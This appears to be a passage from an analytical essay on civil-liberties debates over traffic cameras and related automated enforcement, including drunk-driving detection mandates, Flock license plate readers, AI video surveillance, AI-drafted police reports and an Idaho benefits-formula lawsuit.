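The ACLU's state affiliates have reached very different conclusions about the cameras. In January 2018, the ACLU of Iowa backed a bill that would have voided local camera ordinances and removed the cameras from eight cities and one county. Dawid's *Legislation to Ban Traffic Cameras Creates Odd Political Alliances* (2018) quotes the affiliate's Daniel Zeno as saying, "We don't have to give up due process for safety." Schmitt's Streetsblog NYC article mainly responded to this campaign. She objected that the affiliate preferred police officers to cameras despite racial bias in traffic stops, and that it sought a ban instead of proposing better rules.

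The ACLU of Connecticut was just as firm, and promised to oppose any bill to permit red-light cameras. It objected to owner liability and vendors, and also doubted that the cameras made roads safer, citing a 2008 study by University of South Florida researchers that found more crashes and injuries. Connecticut has since adopted a camera program. Bayness and colleagues single out the program's requirement for written justifications that consider crash history, traffic stops and local poverty. In a Connecticut pilot in work zones, speeding fell from 15 percent to 3 percent after the cameras arrived, according to Deehan.

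In March 2024, the ACLU of Minnesota asked legislators to delay speed and red-light cameras until the state had stronger protections. In its *Letter of Concern*, policy associate Munira Mohamed proposed barring police from the camera database, keeping photos for less time and limiting their use in investigations to speeding and red-light offenses. She also wanted to stop the state from towing cars, using debt collectors or seizing tax refunds over unpaid fines. She worried that cameras would cluster in poor, Black and brown neighborhoods.

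The affiliates were responding to different bills and emphasized different problems, so their positions don't necessarily show a gradual softening. The Iowa and Connecticut affiliates objected to mailing a ticket to an owner who may not have been driving, which better privacy rules can't fix. The Minnesota and Massachusetts affiliates concentrated on data, fines and the placement of cameras, all of which legislators can change without giving up the cameras. The ACLU of Massachusetts doesn't discuss owner liability in its comparison with plate readers, although S.2344 keeps that liability.

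In the national ACLU's April 2026 report with the Policing Project, Bayness and colleagues support speed cameras in the interim only with data and privacy protections. They want cities to choose sites by studying crash risks across the whole area, because placing cameras where they would catch the most speeders could concentrate fines in neighborhoods with badly designed roads. They also cite research finding that higher fines don't make drivers less likely to reoffend, which weakens the safety case for expensive tickets.

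Bayness and colleagues are more enthusiastic about intelligent speed assistance, which uses GPS maps or cameras in the car to identify the speed limit. Passive versions warn the driver, and active ones keep the car from going much faster than the limit. New York City tested active systems in 300 municipal vehicles over more than a million miles and found 99 percent compliance with speed limits and 37 percent less hard braking. By comparison, more than 250,000 vehicles in the city each got more than five speed-camera tickets in 2022.

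Speed limiters avoid most of the ACLU's objections to cameras, because a car that can't speed leads to no speeding tickets, fines or appeals. But depending on their settings, they could also remove the leeway that Stanley defends. A New York proposal would let repeat offenders drive up to 5 mph over the limit.

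## How has Stanley treated other kinds of automated enforcement?

Stanley has written far more about other enforcement technology than about traffic cameras. In that work he worries mostly about data collection, unreliable products and decisions that nobody can check. He discusses full enforcement, the central concern of his ACLU essay, much less often, and he seldom compares the newer systems with ticket cameras.

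### Drunk drivers and phones

A car that won't start for a drunk driver enforces the law more completely than any camera, because it prevents the violation. In November 2021, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to require such technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology must work "passively," so drivers would not have to blow into a tube.

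Stanley wrote about the mandate within days. He accepted its goal, noting that drunk driving causes thousands of preventable deaths a year, but he doubted that anyone knew how to meet it. Software might mistake some people's disabilities for intoxication. A car might have to disable itself while merging onto a highway. A more sensitive system would also catch more drunk drivers but strand more sober ones.

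He set out terms for the technology in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), joint comments to NHTSA from the ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which he signed for the ACLU. The three groups want the system to store as little as possible and outside experts to be able to inspect its software. They also want it to be technically impossible for data to leave the car, much as the best phones can't release their owners' fingerprints. They suspect that an alcohol sensor would protect privacy better than a camera, which could also record passengers. They write that a system sealed in this way is simply part of how the car works, rather than the "arm of the state."

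Stanley seems ready to accept, on these strict terms, a machine that would stop every drunk driver without an officer's involvement. He doesn't explain how this fits with his case against full enforcement. The most likely explanation is the exception he made in the ACLU essay for genuinely dangerous driving. But a driver slightly over the alcohol limit who is fleeing a fire needs the same leeway as Stanley's friend at the red light, and he doesn't raise that problem in his 2021 post.

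The joint comments are also in tension with the essay's trust in police officers. A footnote describes racial disparities and bias as "common across traffic enforcement," including stops and searches. The groups cite this as a reason to keep the data from police, but they don't discuss whether a camera would treat drivers more fairly than an officer.

The mandate has stalled, largely over accuracy. The law called for a final rule by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for the rule and says the agency knows of no product on the market that detects drunk drivers both accurately and passively. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even a 99.9 percent accurate system could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes.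 With one check per trip, the number would actually be about 227 million. The agency also worries about stopping a moving car in its lane, much as Stanley did in 2021.

House Republicans reopened the fight over the mandate in April, according to Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026). In late October, NHTSA still hadn't formally proposed a rule, Fix reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The delay matters because 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the usual legal alcohol limit.

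Stanley was much less accepting of the "textalyzer," a proposed device for checking whether a driver had been using a phone before a crash. A New York bill would have let police use it without a warrant. In *Anti-Distracted Driving "Textalyzer" Technology* (2017), he pointed out that Cellebrite, the company developing it, had not defined "in use." Phones recorded when a text was sent, but not whether the driver had typed it, dictated it or had a program send it automatically. The device also couldn't show whether a passenger had been holding the phone. Owner liability has a similar problem, since a license plate doesn't identify the driver, but Stanley doesn't make that comparison.

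He compared the textalyzer with alcohol tests instead. The Supreme Court allows police to require a breath test without a warrant, but not a blood test, partly because a blood sample can reveal much more about a person. Stanley thought a phone search was closer to the blood test. He did not object to a search if police had evidence that a phone had contributed to the crash and got a warrant. The New York Civil Liberties Union also argued against the bill, and its executive director, Donna Lieberman, stressed that drivers who refused the check would automatically lose their licenses.

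Stanley also wrote that, as a cyclist, he saw distracted driving as "a mortal threat to me." He did consider the victims of dangerous driving in general, though Schmitt had good reason to complain that Stanley overlooked the victims of speeding.

### From recording cars to suspecting drivers

Stanley's writing about data now mostly concerns license plate readers, especially Flock's. Flock combines readings from police and private customers in a shared nationwide database on its own servers. Unlike ticket records, the database includes drivers who broke no rule.

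In *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* (2025), Stanley describes how the uses of this database have multiplied. Search logs obtained by the news site 404 Media showed local officers looking up cars for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A Texas officer had searched nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. Flock also planned to connect its system to commercial data brokers, and had announced live video and a network for businesses to share vehicle watch lists.

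The immigration and abortion searches are strong evidence of mission creep because the police's own logs record them. This evidence is stronger than the examples the ACLU used against ticket cameras in 2000 and 2001, but it involves a different kind of system. The data-broker link and the business network were new products, and Stanley's warnings about blacklists and labor organizers are predictions about how companies might use them.

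According to Stanley, Flock has long replied that its license plate readers (LPRs) don't collect personally identifiable information. That is true only in the narrow sense that a plate number isn't a name. Stanley calls the claim "bogus" because plates are easy to connect to people, and he notes that Flock advertised a new product as a way to "jump from LPR to person." He could also have cited ticket cameras, since mailing a ticket requires matching a plate to its owner.

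A month earlier, in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), he described a change he considered more serious. Flock had announced a feature that alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in several states, and it also sold a search for cars that often travel together. Stanley concluded that the company was analyzing everybody's movements to decide whom police should suspect. Flock supported this reading by urging departments to use its data to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states," although "suspect vehicles" could simply mean cars that police were already looking for.

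Stanley doubts that criminals have a distinctive driving pattern that wouldn't also match far more innocent people. He also worries that software trained on past criminal records would treat living in a heavily policed neighborhood as a sign of guilt. Because Flock is a private company, open-records laws don't apply to it, and outsiders can't find out how its algorithm works or how often it is wrong.

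Neither post mentions ticket cameras, although Stanley's ACLU essay began with plate readers. The danger then was that full enforcement would punish everyone who broke a rule, however slightly. Now it is almost the reverse, because Flock's software could direct police toward people who have broken no rule. A ticket states the violation and explains how to contest it, but a driver whom software flags for an unusual route might never learn why an officer pulled up behind the car.

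### AI video analysis

In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, Stanley (2019) comes closer to his earlier argument about traffic. He writes that recording video had become cheap but watching it was still expensive, so nobody looked at most of it. Justice Department experts had found that a guard's attention fell to unacceptable levels after 20 minutes in front of a screen. Software that can interpret video removes this limit. Hartzog and colleagues had made the same point about the effort each case takes, and Stanley extends it to nearly everything people do in public.

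Here Stanley himself makes the connection to traffic. Vendors were already selling software to detect speeding, parking violations and cars traveling the wrong way, along with tools that raised an alarm when a person loitered or started running. The title of one of his chapters, "AI cameras will enable over-enforcement," would nearly fit the ACLU essay as well.

The software has since improved a great deal, and police can now search for things that no programmer anticipated. In 2019, developers mostly trained it on labeled clips of particular actions, such as hugging, smoking or making a phone call, and it still struggled to recognize the same pedestrian on two different cameras. In August 2025, Stanley reported that Flock used AI to let police search its footage in ordinary language. The company's own example was "landscaping trailer with a ladder."

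Automated enforcement systems still make mistakes often enough to matter. In October 2025, the ACLU published Stanley's post about armed police who handcuffed a young Black man after an AI system mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun. In New York City, AI cameras on two bus routes also wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles for blocking bus lanes, including more than 870 that were legally parked, according to Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. The transit agency blamed programming and mapping problems, canceled the tickets and promised refunds.

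Some traffic cameras now use AI to look through the windshield for drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt. None of the ten posts the ACLU lists for Stanley between June 29 and August 28, 2026, is about these cameras, and his views on similar technology don't establish a position on them. One of his main objections to the textalyzer was that it couldn't show who was holding the phone, which a photograph could. But the camera would have to look inside every passing car, and the 2024 comments he signed warned about what a camera pointed at the driver could reveal.

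### Testing the product and trusting the vendor

Stanley thinks a city should find out whether a surveillance product works before debating privacy. In *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products* (2024), he urges communities not to adopt any new technology that an independent party hasn't tested. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, had tested all of Flock's major competitors, but Flock refused to let it obtain one of its plate readers. Flock still advertised its technology as "best-in-class, consistently performing above other vendors."

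The refusal doesn't prove that Flock's readers are inaccurate, but it leaves a city with only Flock's own claims about their accuracy. Stanley adds that a misread plate can lead police to point guns at an innocent driver. Some laboratories are also less independent than they look. The security company Evolv publicized favorable tests of its AI metal detectors by a center at the University of Southern Mississippi. IPVM and the BBC later reported that the center had worked with Evolv to hide poor results.

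Stanley doesn't apply any of this to ticket cameras, which need a somewhat different check. The yearly inspection in the Massachusetts bill would show whether an installed camera still measured speed correctly. Before a city signs a contract, he wants evidence that the product can do what its maker promises. Inspecting the equipment alone isn't enough, since the agency traced the errors from New York's bus cameras to programming and maps.

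His latest argument about vendors concerns police reports, which often determine whether an automated alert leads to a prosecution. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024), Stanley objected that AI drafting software was unreliable and biased and could interfere with an officer's memory of events. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026), he adds that the vendor may have an interest in what the report says. Axon's Draft One, apparently the most widely used product, turns body-camera audio into a first draft. Axon also sells Tasers, drones and plate readers, so it has an interest in how reports describe them.

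Stanley has documentary evidence of such an interest at another company. Vigilant Solutions, which sold plate readers, told police in a training slideshow to leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells AI report-writing software. Stanley fears that a company could train its software to make such omissions automatically, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests. He adds, "I doubt that any of these AI-report companies are doing this yet." The slideshow is good evidence of a motive, but it is not evidence that any company has acted on it through AI.

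Steinhardt's complaint about "bounty contracts" was also about a vendor's motives, though Stanley doesn't bring it up. Cities can fix that problem by paying a camera company a flat fee. That wouldn't help with police reports, because Axon would want its Tasers to look good however the city paid for the software. In October 2025, California's governor signed a law requiring police to label reports written with AI and to keep an audit trail, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. A defendant can learn from the label that software helped write the report, but not whether the vendor had trained it to leave something out.

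### A benefits formula in Idaho

Stanley gives his fullest account of due process in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), an interview with Richard Eppink, legal director of the ACLU of Idaho. They discussed *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action for about 4,000 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, many of whom had suddenly lost 20 or 30 percent of their yearly Medicaid assistance.

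The "artificial intelligence" in the title was an Excel spreadsheet. Each year an assessor interviewed the recipient and entered the answers, and a formula calculated how much the person could spend on care. When the ACLU of Idaho asked how the formula worked, the state said it was a trade secret. Within weeks of the lawsuit, a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

Experts hired by the ACLU then found that the state had built the formula from old records and had to discard two-thirds of them because of errors. The state's own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions, and the formula was also statistically flawed. When Eppink questioned officials under oath, each said somebody else understood the calculation. He blamed people's habit of trusting whatever a computer produces, which is close to the automation bias that Hartzog and colleagues describe.

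In 2016, the court held that the formula was arbitrary enough to violate due process. It ordered Idaho to overhaul the system, use good data, and test and update the system regularly. These requirements apply to the formula itself, so they go further than a right to appeal each result.

Stanley doesn't compare the Idaho case with traffic tickets, and ticketed drivers are better off in one respect, because the notice tells them what they are accused of doing. But the case complicates his hope that human judgment will soften automated rules. In Idaho, a person met every recipient face to face, yet the spreadsheet still set the amount. A reviewer who can only confirm what the camera recorded has similarly little room for judgment.

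The lawsuit also shows how hard it is for outsiders to expose a faulty system. Eppink said testing the formula cost about $50,000, which no driver would spend to fight a $25 ticket. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), he told a Senate committee that the families got access to Idaho's algorithms only by suing. That September, a federal judge rejected another attempt by the state to keep its decision-making procedures secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Says State's Secret System "Defies Logic"* (2023).
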